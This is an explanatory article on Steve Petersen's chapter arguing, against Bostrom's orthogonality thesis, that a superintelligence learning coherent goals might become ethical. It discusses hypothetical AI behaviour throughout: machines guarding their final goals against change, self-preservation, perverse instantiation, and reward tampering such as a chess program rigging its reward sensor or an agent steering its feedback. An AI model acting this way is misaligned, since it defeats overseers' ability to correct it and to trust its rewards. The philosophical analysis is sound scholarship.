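# Steve Petersen's "Superintelligence as Superethical": would coherent goals make a superintelligence ethical?

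## Bostrom's case for dangerous goals, 2012–2014

*Superintelligence as Superethical* is a book chapter by the philosopher Steve Petersen on whether a machine far more intelligent than any human would also be ethical. Petersen argues that it might, so long as its goals are too complex to program and it has to learn them. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical in this way. The preprint dates from September 2016, and the chapter was published in 2017 as chapter 21 of *Robot Ethics 2.0*, which Patrick Lin, Ryan Jenkins and Keith Abney edited for Oxford University Press. Petersen is a professor of philosophy at Niagara University. His curriculum vitae gives the title of his doctoral dissertation as "Belief-Desire Coherence", and the chapter's argument also depends on coherence between beliefs and desires.

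Petersen is replying to Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom worked out a view of how intelligence relates to motivation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and carried it into his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The worry, as Petersen retells it, starts with a machine about as intelligent as people. That machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and before long people would be to the machine roughly what mice are to people now. The outcome would then depend on the machine's goals.

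Bostrom and Petersen both rely on an old distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent seeks a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to achieve another goal. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. AlphaZero came to value its queen above its knights, but only because keeping the queen usually leads to a win. It sacrifices the queen when that wins the game, because winning is its final goal. Similarly, people want money for things like a holiday, and they want the holiday for something like feeling good, which they want for its own sake.

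Bostrom's best-known example is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its instrumental goals would include mining ore and removing anyone who might get in the way, and it could also use human bodies as material. It could do terrible harm without malice. Petersen says that nobody thinks this particular machine is likely. The example is meant to show that a mind without human evolutionary history need not have anything like human goals.

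### The orthogonality thesis

To explain how something so intelligent could have such a stupid goal, Bostrom begins by asking the reader to picture the space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains are nearly identical, so they are close neighbours in that space. An alien might be expected to care about food, injury or offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its one basic goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever. Bostrom adds that a machine with such a simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with humanlike values.

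Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The word "orthogonal" comes from geometry. Intelligence and final goals can be pictured as two axes at right angles, with each point on the graph standing for a possible agent.

The words "in principle" limit Bostrom's claim to which agents are logically possible. He warns in a footnote that it does not follow that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal would be easy in practice. Nor does it follow that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally likely to come about. He also allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complex motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. So one can accept the thesis and still think that most superintelligences, built in the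 ways people would actually build them, would turn out well. Petersen's argument is about likelihood and depends on the thesis leaving this possibility open.

Bostrom answers the natural objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that turning everyone into paperclips is wrong, and would stop. One answer comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. On that view, a machine could believe that what it is doing is wrong and carry on regardless. Bostrom draws on this view but does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent without having those beliefs. It might also be built so differently from humans that it has nothing that works like human beliefs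 and desires.

Bostrom's argument also depends heavily on his definition of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning. He deliberately avoids the richer word "rationality", because some philosophers hold that certain final goals are irrational in themselves. Bostrom says they may be right, and that there may even be objective moral facts that move every fully rational agent who grasps them. But a machine could plan superbly without being able to grasp such facts. The definition suits Bostrom's purpose, which is to predict what powerful systems would do, since a machine that plans well enough to overwhelm humanity is dangerous whether or not philosophers call it rational. One might still object that it makes the thesis true almost by definition. Petersen accepts the definition, so he cannot make his case simply by building ethics into the meaning of "intelligent".

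### Armstrong's defence

Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, gives a longer argument in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes at the start that the thesis is false if taken quite literally. An agent that sought to become much less efficient could hardly have become intelligent in the first place, and an agent whose goal took five planets' worth of material to describe could not function. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unmanageably complex. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

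He first cites AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI acts to maximize a reward signal, and in theory no other agent does better by more than a fixed amount. Its design is the same whatever the reward is for, so it would pursue paperclips as competently as famine relief if the signal were tied to paperclips instead.

No computer could run AIXI, because it is incomputable, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment. He imagines giving an AIXI-like agent some goal G, unlimited resources, and the task of designing a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue G. If the agent can succeed, then a real machine with goal G is possible, even though the agent itself is not. Anyone who denies the thesis for G has to say that the agent would fail, and that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive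 would fail too.

Armstrong claims less about machines that people could build. He says his arguments make the thesis more likely for them but don't prove it. One argument uses an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about what a given action would lead to. If an oracle is connected to a human-level machine with goal G, the machine can query it about each of its options and pick the one that best serves G. Together they amount to a superintelligence with goal G. To rule this out, one would have to believe that only agents with certain goals can have first-rate foresight, which is implausible. Armstrong also repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

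All this seems right for any goal that someone can turn into a reward signal. Armstrong himself speaks of "measurable" goals, however, and says in a footnote that he will ignore the problems that measuring them brings up. Those are the problems that interest Petersen, who complains that AIXI and designs like it simply take the specification of the goal for granted. Armstrong shows that a machine could serve almost any goal once it has one. How a machine would come to have a complicated goal is a separate matter, and his argument leaves it open. (The thesis itself is still in dispute, as Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* makes plain.)

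### Why the machine would keep its goal

People sometimes outgrow bad goals, but Bostrom thinks a capable agent would have reason to prevent this in itself. He argues that some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for nearly every final goal, so we can expect an intelligent agent to adopt them even if we don't know its final goals. The instrumental goal that matters most for Petersen is goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged.

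1. An agent has a final goal, and how far the world fulfils it depends partly on what the agent does in the future.
2. The agent is more likely to work towards that goal in the future if it still has the goal then.
3. A change of final goal would therefore make the present goal less likely to succeed.
4. The agent chooses what to do now by its present goal, since it has no other to choose by.
5. So it has a reason now to prevent the change.

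If a paperclip maximizer predicted that it would become philanthropic, it would expect this to result in fewer paperclips, so it would try to prevent the change. It would do so even though the later, philanthropic machine would approve of the change.

The argument covers only final goals. An intelligent agent will constantly replace its instrumental goals as it learns more. Bostrom lists exceptions even for final goals. An agent might give itself the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might already have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent moved by compassion. It might discard a part of its goals that is unlikely ever to justify the storage it uses.

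Bostrom then makes two remarks about human beings that bear on Petersen's case. He says that people often seem content to let their final goals drift, and that this may be because they do not know precisely what those goals are. In that case, perhaps only their beliefs about the goals change. He also observes that human goals can be inconsistent, so some people might want to modify their final goals to reduce the inconsistency. Bostrom does not develop either remark, but Petersen's chapter centres on an agent that is unsure of its final goal and tries to bring its conflicting aims into order.

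Petersen also takes from this passage Bostrom's suggestion that continuity of goals may be a key part of what survival means for a software agent, since it can copy itself and move between bodies. Bostrom calls a series of processes that share goals a "teleological thread".

### Smiles, happiness and code

If a superintelligence will defend whatever final goal it starts with, its makers must choose that goal carefully. Suppose they tell it to make us smile, perhaps expecting it to tell jokes or improve our lives. It could instead "paralyze human facial musculatures", a phrase Petersen quotes from Bostrom. Bostrom calls it perverse instantiation when a machine meets its goal literally but in a way its makers never intended. Petersen compares this to the way genies grant wishes in fairy tales. He also cites a more extreme example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a machine with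 the goal of maximizing smiles fills the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

According to *Superintelligence 12*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, perverse instantiation can happen only after a great deal of success in building AI, because only an unprecedentedly competent machine could do it. Developers would also have no chance to try again afterward.

Bostrom explains why it is so hard to fix this by asking for happiness instead of smiles. The programmer needs a utility function, a rule that scores every possible world, in this case by how much happiness it contains. Programming languages have no basic term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it. A philosopher's paraphrase such as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" does not help, because it only replaces one human concept with several others. The programmer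 has to break the definition down into terms in the programming language, and finally into mathematical operators and the addresses of individual memory registers. Defining justice, freedom or democracy would raise the same problem.

Petersen adds that philosophers cannot even agree on the paraphrases. He quotes Bostrom as saying that explicitly coding a complete representation of human goals "appears to be hopelessly out of reach". He thinks the difficulty extends far beyond human values, since even "paperclip" is much vaguer than it looks.

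Writing the values out by hand is only one of the methods Bostrom considers for getting an AI to pursue its makers' goals, which he calls the value-loading problem. As Petersen reads him, his proposals for giving a machine complex human values are all ways of having the machine learn them. Petersen points out that engineers already design machines to learn tasks that are too complex to program. The idea is at least as old as Alan Turing, and it is how programs came to beat professionals at go. But a go program learns the means to a goal that somebody has fixed beforehand, whereas in value learning the machine must find out what its final goal is. In AI-VL, the version Bostrom prefers, the machine weighs many candidate goals by the probability that each is the right one.

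### Arguing from Bostrom's own premises

Petersen agrees with Bostrom that the danger deserves serious attention now, so "rebuking", the word used in Niagara University's notice of the chapter, *Dr. Steve Petersen Offers Outlook on Coexistence of Humans & Robots*, is too strong. He wants a better estimate of the danger's size because overestimating and underestimating it can both do harm. Donors were already moving money to AI safety that would otherwise have gone to people who were starving, and too much caution could delay a friendly superintelligence that might end famine or cancer. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen says he was a sceptic when he started reading the literature and was frightened by the time he finished. He calls the chapter the best comfort he could find, though "pretty cold" comfort.

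Petersen plays devil's advocate using Bostrom's own ideas. Nobody can build a complex final goal into a superintelligence in advance, so, as Bostrom agrees, the machine must learn its final goal. Petersen argues that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it, and "this is where ethics can get a foothold". He interprets goal-content integrity, which Bostrom uses to explain why a bad goal would last, as a requirement that an agent's goals cohere over time. He adds one premise of his own, that this coherence extends back to the intentions of the machine's makers.

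Because Petersen argues from Bostrom's premises, Bostrom can't reject the conclusion without giving up something he has said or finding a fault in the reasoning. But the argument is less persuasive to anyone who never shared those premises. Some of them are also Petersen's inferences from what Bostrom wrote. When Petersen lists them at the end of the chapter, he says of each that something in Bostrom "suggests" it. For example, Bostrom proposed AI-VL, but the claim that a machine learns its final goals best by seeking coherence is Petersen's reading of that proposal.

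## How a machine could learn its final goal, 2017–2020

Petersen begins by asking what a paperclip maximizer should count as a paperclip. The candidates include staples, C-clamps, clips only 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy they would snap at first use, and clips in a computer simulation. A person could ignore these questions, but a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would have to answer them, because a tonne of steel makes vastly more 20-nanometre clips than ordinary ones.

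Petersen asks whether a paperclip that looks ordinary still counts as one if nobody can ever use it, because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. If a paperclip needs "a fighting chance of being useful", he says, the machine is considerably less threatening. It would still not be safe, since it might keep a few people captive to clip paper, but it would have a reason not to kill everyone.

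Programmers could settle some of these questions in advance, but there would always be more. It would not help to give the machine a sample clip to scan and tell it to make things like that, because things can be like the sample in countless ways, down to the dust on its surface. Perverse instantiation happens in gaps of this kind. Petersen expects them in any goal that is even a bit abstract, so the machine has to fill them in for itself. (At the end of the chapter he comes back to goals that might be simple enough to write out in full.)

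### Hume's dilemma

A machine can test an instrumental goal by checking whether it serves the final goal. If mining ore brings in raw material, the paperclip maximizer keeps mining, and if it doesn't, the machine tries something else. It is hard to see what could test the final goal, since the other goals are tested against it. Petersen turns this into an argument he calls Hume's dilemma, which starts by supposing that a machine gives up its final goal for another one.

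- If it had a reason, the old goal must have fallen short of some standard that the machine already accepted. Meeting that standard was then its real final goal, and the goal it gave up was only a means.
- If it had no reason, the change was arbitrary. The machine has a different goal, but it hasn't learned anything.

In neither case has it learned a final goal. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen explains that a system learns from feedback, by measuring how far things are from how they should be, so whatever it learns must be partly a description that can turn out wrong. "Gather the purple berries" is an instruction to an animal, but it is also a guess that the berries are good to eat, which experience can refute. A purely final goal contains no such guess. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe a similar contrast between beliefs and intentions. Someone who intends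 to go shopping on Wednesday has no reason to drop the intention just because the shopping isn't done yet, but someone who finds that a belief doesn't match the world has a reason to drop the belief.

The dilemma is also a problem for Bostrom's value-learning proposals. If nobody can program a complex final goal and no machine can learn one, no machine will have one.

### Scrooge and specificationism

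But people do seem to learn new final goals. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who comes to value good cheer above money. Readers think that Scrooge's basic values have changed and that he is better for it. A defender of Hume could say that Scrooge wanted happiness all along and only found a better way to get it. Petersen allows this description but thinks it explains very little, because "happiness" is too vague to guide anyone. Aristotle had already complained that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude without a clearer account of what happiness is. When Scrooge works out what happiness would be for him, he is deciding what he ultimately wants as much as finding a means to it.

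Petersen draws here on specificationism, the view that one can reason about final ends by making vague ends more specific. He names a 1962 paper by Aurel Kolnai and a 1975 paper by David Wiggins as its key texts, and he takes his definition from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. Millgram's *Specificationism* (2008) opens with Aramis, a French transport project of the 1970s and 1980s on which government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs. Passengers would enter a destination and ride there without changes or stops. It was easy to agree that someone should build this, but nobody could yet ask a supplier to bid on a part because nobody had finished deciding what to build.

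Hume's defenders can reply that engineers prefer one design to another because they also want the system to be cheap, safe or quick, and these look like goals they had from the start. If so, making one goal specific always relies on other goals that nobody has learned. Petersen answers that the standard for a good specification is overall coherence, meaning how well all the agent's goals and beliefs fit together. He holds that this standard has enough substance to guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal itself. His solution to the dilemma depends on that claim, part of which he gives up in 2020.

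### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

A goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres is incoherent, so a machine with that goal has to change something. Beliefs also affect goals, because a machine cannot coherently aim to make clips from a material it believes does not exist. Goals in turn affect which beliefs a machine acquires. No one can learn every truth, so a machine that wants stronger, lighter clips has a reason to study materials science first.

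For a more exact account of coherence, Petersen points to Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt's model in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997), which treats coherence as a sorting problem.

1. List the elements, which may be beliefs, goals, actions or anything else that can fit together or clash.
2. Put a positive constraint between two elements that fit and a negative constraint between two that clash, and give each constraint a weight.
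3. Sort every element into one of two groups, accepted or rejected.
4. Count a positive constraint as satisfied if both its elements are in the same group, and a negative constraint as satisfied if they are in different groups.
5. Add up the weights of the satisfied constraints to get a total, W. The most coherent sorting is the one with the highest W.

In practical reasoning, the elements are actions and goals. An action has a positive constraint with a goal it helps achieve, while incompatible actions, such as taking a trip to Paris and a trip to London at the same time, have a negative constraint with each other.

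An invented case has three elements: the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, the rule that 20-nanometre clips count, and the rule that a clip must be able to hold paper. Counting tiny clips fits the goal with a weight of 2, because it raises the total. Requiring clips to hold paper fits the goal with a weight of only 1, because the goal is about paperclips. The two rules clash, with a weight of 3. If the machine keeps the goal and counts tiny clips, W is 2 + 3 = 5. If it keeps the goal and requires clips to hold paper, W is 1 + 3 = 4. If it keeps all three elements, W is 2 + 1 = 3. So the machine drops the rule that a paperclip must hold paper. If that rule had fit the goal with a weight of 3, the machine would have dropped the rule that tiny clips count instead.

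Coherence reasoning resolves the conflict either way, but the weights determine how. The definition is also incomplete, because W would stay the same if the machine swapped everything it accepts with everything it rejects. Some elements therefore need to be favored from the start, which the constraints alone do not do.

The best sorting can also be hard to find. A problem with 100 elements has about 10^30 possible sortings, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that, on a widely held assumption in computer science, no efficient method solves every such problem exactly. They also describe good approximate methods, so the difficulty doesn't show that a machine couldn't reason this way. Petersen compares the task to planning wedding seating, which people manage without finding the best possible plan.

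Petersen does not commit to this model. He calls the exact nature of coherence reasoning "up for grabs". In a footnote he leans towards an alternative based on minimum description length, which favours the theory that allows the shortest overall description of the data. Different accounts of coherence could lead the same machine to different goals, so his argument is incomplete until someone chooses between them.

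### Averaging over possible goals

Bostrom's AI-VL adapts a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen writes its weighted average of the candidate goals as a formula:

Û(w) = Σ Uᵢ(w) · P(ν(Uᵢ) | w)

- w is a possible world, a complete way that things could be.
- Uᵢ is one of the candidate utility functions, and Uᵢ(w) is the score it gives to w.
- ν is the value criterion, the test of which utility function is the right one, and ν(Uᵢ) is the statement that Uᵢ passes the test.
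- P(ν(Uᵢ) | w) is the probability of that statement if w is the actual world.
- Σ means that the machine adds up the results for all the candidates, and Û(w) is its overall estimate of how good w is.

If the machine assigns a 3% probability to one function and 17% to another, it multiplies their scores by 0.03 and 0.17 before adding them to the total.

Petersen counts AI-VL as coherence reasoning because the machine uses its beliefs about the world, including its guesses about the right utility function, to work out its goals, and uses its goals to decide which beliefs to form. The resemblance is only partial, because anything can be revised in coherence reasoning, whereas AI-VL never revises its value criterion. *Superintelligence 21*, another set of notes for the reading group on Bostrom's book, compares the machine to a person who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs.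 The person keeps wanting to help her while revising their guesses about her needs.

The idea that values fit together could still help such a learner. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes that a machine could infer some of a person's values from their other values, as well as from their behaviour. Utility functions tend to hide this possibility because they leave out how one value serves another.

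AI-VL does not guarantee that a machine unsure of its goal will be cautious, as the following example shows. Its numbers come from neither Petersen nor Bostrom. World 1 contains 1,000,000 paperclips that nobody can use, and world 2 contains 10,000 usable ones. The machine is unsure whether to count every clip or only the usable ones.

| Utility function | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every clip | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
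| Counts only usable clips | 0 | 10,000 |

Both functions give one point per clip, so they share a scale. Let p be the weight on the function that counts every clip, with the same value in both worlds. World 1 scores 1,000,000p. World 2 scores 10,000p + 10,000(1 − p), which is 10,000 for any p. World 1 scores higher whenever p is above 1%. A machine that was 98% sure that only usable clips count would still choose world 1, by 20,000 points to 10,000.

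This happens because the function with the biggest numbers dominates the average, even when the machine thinks that function is probably wrong. Designers could rescale the functions so that each gives the world it ranks highest a score of 1. World 1 would then need a p of just over 50% to win. But the formula does not specify which scale is right, and the choice here moves the threshold from 1% to 50%.

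Uncertainty does give the machine a reason to find out more before it acts. With p at 2%, a machine that could learn the right function without losing any points would expect 0.02 × 1,000,000 + 0.98 × 10,000 = 29,800 points, which is 9,800 more than the 20,000 it would expect if it chose world 1 immediately. If asking or waiting would lose it more than that, the machine acts without learning the function.

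### Changing the goal to suit the world

In the 2020 essay, Petersen concedes that AI-VL does not seem to learn a final goal, because its real final goal is the value criterion, which stays fixed. Bostrom had similarly said that learning changes only the machine's beliefs about its goal. One of his examples is a machine told to realize the values described in an envelope. Petersen thinks such a machine would have little incentive to harm people while finding out what the envelope said, since it would think that harming them probably went against those values. Judging by the paperclip numbers, however, a probable conflict with those values may not be enough to deter it.

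Petersen still calls this learning a final goal, because the machine makes a vague goal more precise, as Scrooge does. But he now adds that one could call maximal coherence "the true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal of such an agent". In the 2017 chapter, he held that coherence was too formal to be a goal at all. He now accepts the half of Hume's dilemma on which the standard for learning is the real final goal, and replies that a standard this abstract leaves plenty to learn. He also says that no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake and that it has to start with some other wants, such as food or images of paperclips. A coherent machine's eventual goals therefore depend partly on what its makers had it want first.

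A machine that can revise its goals in light of its beliefs can also go wrong in a new way, because it will be under pressure to settle on goals that are easy to achieve. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing". People do it when they come to want whatever they already have or can easily get, as when someone who can't reach the grapes decides that they were probably sour. It is the reverse of wishful thinking, in which people believe that things are as they want them to be.

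In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe an example that Petersen cites. A chess program assigns a probability of two-thirds to losing being worth −1 and one-third to its being worth +1. It can either keep the position neutral, which is worth 0 in both cases, or lose on purpose and rig its reward sensor to read 1. A reading of 1 after a loss is consistent only with losing being worth +1. The program would therefore become certain that losing is good and value its loss at 1, so it prefers losing to the neutral position.

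Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to forbid any action that the machine expects to shift its beliefs about the right utility function in a particular direction. Similarly, seeing milk in the fridge can tell you that there is milk, but deciding to look should not. Under this rule, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program no longer tries to lose. In a toy simulation, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose to corrupt its reward signal, while under most settings an agent following the rule had only options that left the signal intact. The proof covers a machine that acts once and receives one reward, and Petersen shares their doubts about how far it generalizes.

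In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study the same danger with the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on a parent's advice. Success as a banker is worth 10 and is easier to achieve than success as a doctor, which is worth 1. If the child knows that its mother will recommend banking and its father medicine, it can get the advice it wants by choosing whom to ask, without learning anything. Their strongest safeguard is to make the right reward function depend only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not influence.

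That safeguard fits badly with Petersen's picture because it depends on there already being a fact about which goal is right. If a machine settles its goal by making its own beliefs and desires cohere, and any of them may change, there may be no such fact for it to discover. A fixed value criterion would supply one, but someone would have to write that criterion.

### Blended goals and the recipe problem

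Petersen suggests building a complex goal out of many simple ones. He calls the resulting agents "miktotelic", from the Greek for blended goals. A machine that gets a reward whenever its camera shows a big pile of paperclips could tape a photograph of one over the lens, and it is not clear whether its goal is paperclips or pictures of them. If it also gets rewards for the feel of wire going in and the tinkle of clips landing on the pile, faking all the signals together is harder, and it is more plausible that the machine's goal is to make paperclips. Petersen thinks that evolution did something like this to humans, since separate rewards for eating, sex and caring for young lead enough people to reproduce.

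Petersen hopes that the same method could work for happiness. Designers might reward a machine for signs such as smiles, laughter, contented sighs, a lack of coercion and certain brain scans. While trying to balance these signals, the machine might suspect that one thing lies behind most of them and start to investigate it. Petersen stresses that this is only a possibility. People often enjoy evolution's rewards without reproducing, and he warns that designers would have to do at least as well as eons of natural selection.

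The machine would also have to trade the simple goals off against one another. Petersen illustrates this with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Raiffa recalled that he and his wife scored and weighed ten objectives. Petersen makes up scores for three:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain total | Average with weights 5, 3, 2 | Average with weights 3, 3, 4 |
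|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 6.1 | 6.9 |

Columbia has the higher unweighted total, although Harvard scores better on two of the three objectives. With the same scores, Harvard wins if research is given the most weight, and Columbia wins if culture is.

Petersen argues that some weights must be better than others, because people agonize over such choices in the belief that one option really is better for them. He thinks this is what makes it true that the simple values add up to some further value, like happiness. But people might agonize just as much if no set of weights were correct. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, warns that single utility functions cause problems when a system has to pursue several independent objectives that it cannot reduce to one another. Petersen acknowledges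 that the machine needs one overall measure to choose an action, but that if it could exchange each goal freely for any other, they would not really be separate goals. He suggests adding rules, for example that one kind of reward should always outweigh another, or that the machine should incur a steep penalty if some signal stays too low for too long, but the designers would have to get each of these rules right too.

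Petersen calls this the recipe problem. The designers must work out which simple goals, in what mixture, would blend into a complex goal that is friendly to humans. Coherence reasoning cannot choose the mixture for them, because it works on the goals and constraints they put in. A cook can adjust a recipe after trying it, but Petersen writes that with a superintelligence "our first trial (and error) is likely to be our last".

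## From coherent goals to ethical ones, 2017

A machine's goals could all fit together and still be terrible. Some philosophers, in a tradition that goes back to Immanuel Kant, deny this because they think anyone who acts on a fully consistent policy is acting ethically. Petersen thinks the best defence of the Kantian view may be Christine Korsgaard's in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992). If she is right, and a machine must have coherent goals to be intelligent, every superintelligence will be ethical.

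### Korsgaard and the coherent Caligula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains Korsgaard's argument roughly as follows.

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. When they decide that it does, they give value to the thing they want.
3. The value of their ends therefore depends on their own capacity to reason and choose, which Korsgaard calls "humanity".
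4. So anyone who values anything must also value humanity in themselves.
5. Other people have the same capacity, so it would be incoherent not to value humanity in them too.

On this view, a member of the Mafia fails as a rational agent because he cannot justify what he does by principles that hold for everyone. Critics object to the fourth step because something can be a condition of value without being valuable. For example, people can enjoy a picnic without valuing the gravity it depends on.

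Allan Gibbard replied to Korsgaard in 1999 with a counterexample. He imagined a thoroughly coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. The philosopher Sharon Street accepts that such a person is conceivable and that he would have reasons to torture people for fun. He can easily meet her thin standard of coherence. As *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains, that standard rules out judging that you ought to do something while also judging that you have no reason to take a step you know is necessary for doing it.

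Other philosophers explain Caligula's mistake differently. James Lenman blames a political collapse rather than a flaw in his reflection, and Dale Dorsey says that someone like him is socially dysfunctional and defeats himself. Neither reply is very reassuring about a superintelligence, which may not need a society.

Petersen calls the Kantian view highly controversial and does not rely on it. He claims that coherence leads to ethics only when combined with "certain arcane but crucial beliefs" about where one agent ends and another begins, and that any superintelligence would have these beliefs.

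### Future Tuesday Indifference

Petersen gets to these beliefs through an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone. He has no false beliefs, and his indifference is simply a fact about him.

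Parfit concludes that some final goals are irrational. Turning conscious beings into paperclips might be one of them, in which case a rational superintelligence would not have that goal. Bostrom answers that someone with an irrational final goal could still be excellent at planning and prediction, which is all he means by intelligence.

Petersen responds that Bostrom's answer requires a sharp distinction between final and instrumental goals, but the distinction becomes unclear when an agent has to work out what a complex goal amounts to. He also argues that Bostrom's own principle of goal-content integrity, an agent's reason to keep its final goals unchanged, counts against Bostrom.

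Petersen borrows a character, Hortense, from a 2009 paper by Street. Hortense has Future Tuesday Indifference, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel unless she stops herself. She could hire thugs to drag her to the appointment, but her Tuesday self will remember every detail of the plan. Street describes her as "a person at war with herself". Petersen says it looks more as if Hortense changes her final goals twice a week, which violates goal-content integrity and so makes her instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's standards.

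This is too quick. Goal-content integrity gives an agent a reason to protect its present goals from its future self, and the thugs are a crude way of doing that. A machine that could edit its own code could instead delete the concern it has on Tuesdays for that day's pain. It would then be indifferent to Tuesday pain on every day of the week. This would end the conflict between its present and future selves, but the machine would still have the strange goal.

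Street herself defends Future Tuesday Indifference as potentially coherent. She describes another character, Indy, whose psychology changes every seven days because of a bizarre evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he feels pain but is as detached from it as a Buddhist monk. Petersen concedes in a footnote that Indy is coherent. He thinks this is because Indy is really avoiding the distress that pain usually causes, and on Tuesdays pain doesn't distress him.

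Richard Chappell makes a similar point in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) and then removes the complication. He has Indy choose between intense suffering in an experience machine on Tuesday and moderate suffering in it on Wednesday. The machine might first brainwash Indy into thinking Tuesday was Wednesday, so that his usual detachment would not help. If Indy picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, Chappell says, he only seemed reasonable, and real Future Tuesday Indifference seems as irrational as ever.

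Chappell may well be right, but his verdict helps Parfit more than Petersen. An agent who had the same preference every day would have no reason to plot against his future self. If he is irrational, it is because the day of the week is a silly thing to care about, and Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't cover that kind of irrationality. Consistency over time rules out Hortense, but not an agent with a stable, terrible goal.

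### Copies and teleological threads

Petersen also uses Hortense to raise the problem of personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person through change. Hortense's plans conflict so badly that Street is tempted to count two agents in one body, and Petersen suggests that people generally treat such deep conflict as a sign of more than one agent. Similarly, a future self with fundamentally different final goals would arguably be someone else.

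Such cases are mostly theoretical among humans, though Petersen thinks ordinary procrastination is a mild one. They would be common among software agents. Bostrom expects advanced programs to be able to copy themselves, swap memories, download skills and rewrite their own personalities. He says a population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate, lasting persons. It might then make more sense to tell agents apart by their teleological threads, the goals that carry on from one process to the next, than by their bodies or memories.

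Petersen thinks this weakens an old defence of self-interest. Thomas Nagel and Parfit both tried to extend people's concern for their future selves to other people. The usual objection is that if I give something up for my own future, I get the benefit later, but if I give it up for you, I don't. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought common sense supported this objection, since the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental".

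That distinction is much less clear for programs. Suppose a program gives up computing time on Monday to have more on Friday, and on Wednesday someone copies it onto a second computer. If only one of the two copies gets the extra time, it is hard to say whether the original program benefited from the trade. Petersen adds that if software can be intelligent enough to matter morally, which Bostrom accepts, copying it shows that there is no sharp line between morally valuable persons in general.

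But Sidgwick's distinction between persons defends egoism, and a paperclip maximizer isn't an egoist. It would already sacrifice itself for a copy, or sacrifice the copy, if that meant more paperclips. Learning that the boundaries between persons are vague gives it no reason to care about persons. Teleological threads also unite copies by their shared goal, so they still separate a machine from people whose goals are different.

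### From successors to predecessors

Petersen's answer depends on the machine not yet knowing exactly what its goal is. He calls a future self or descendant in the same teleological thread a "successor", and a past self or ancestor a "predecessor". A coherent machine directs its successors towards its own goals, and it can see that its predecessors directed it towards theirs. So, Petersen argues, learning its predecessors' goals is at least highly relevant to learning its own, and may even be the same thing.

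The human designers are among these predecessors, and it hardly matters to the thread that they are biological. The machine can work out why people would want more paperclips and when they would stop wanting them, so it settles on the friendlier goal of making useful ones.

Petersen adds this premise to Bostrom's, and it does not follow from goal-content integrity. An agent has a reason to pass on its goals because its successors' actions will affect whether those goals are achieved. But taking up a predecessor's goals does not advance the agent's present goals unless the two agree. If they disagree, goal-content integrity gives the agent a reason to resist the predecessor.

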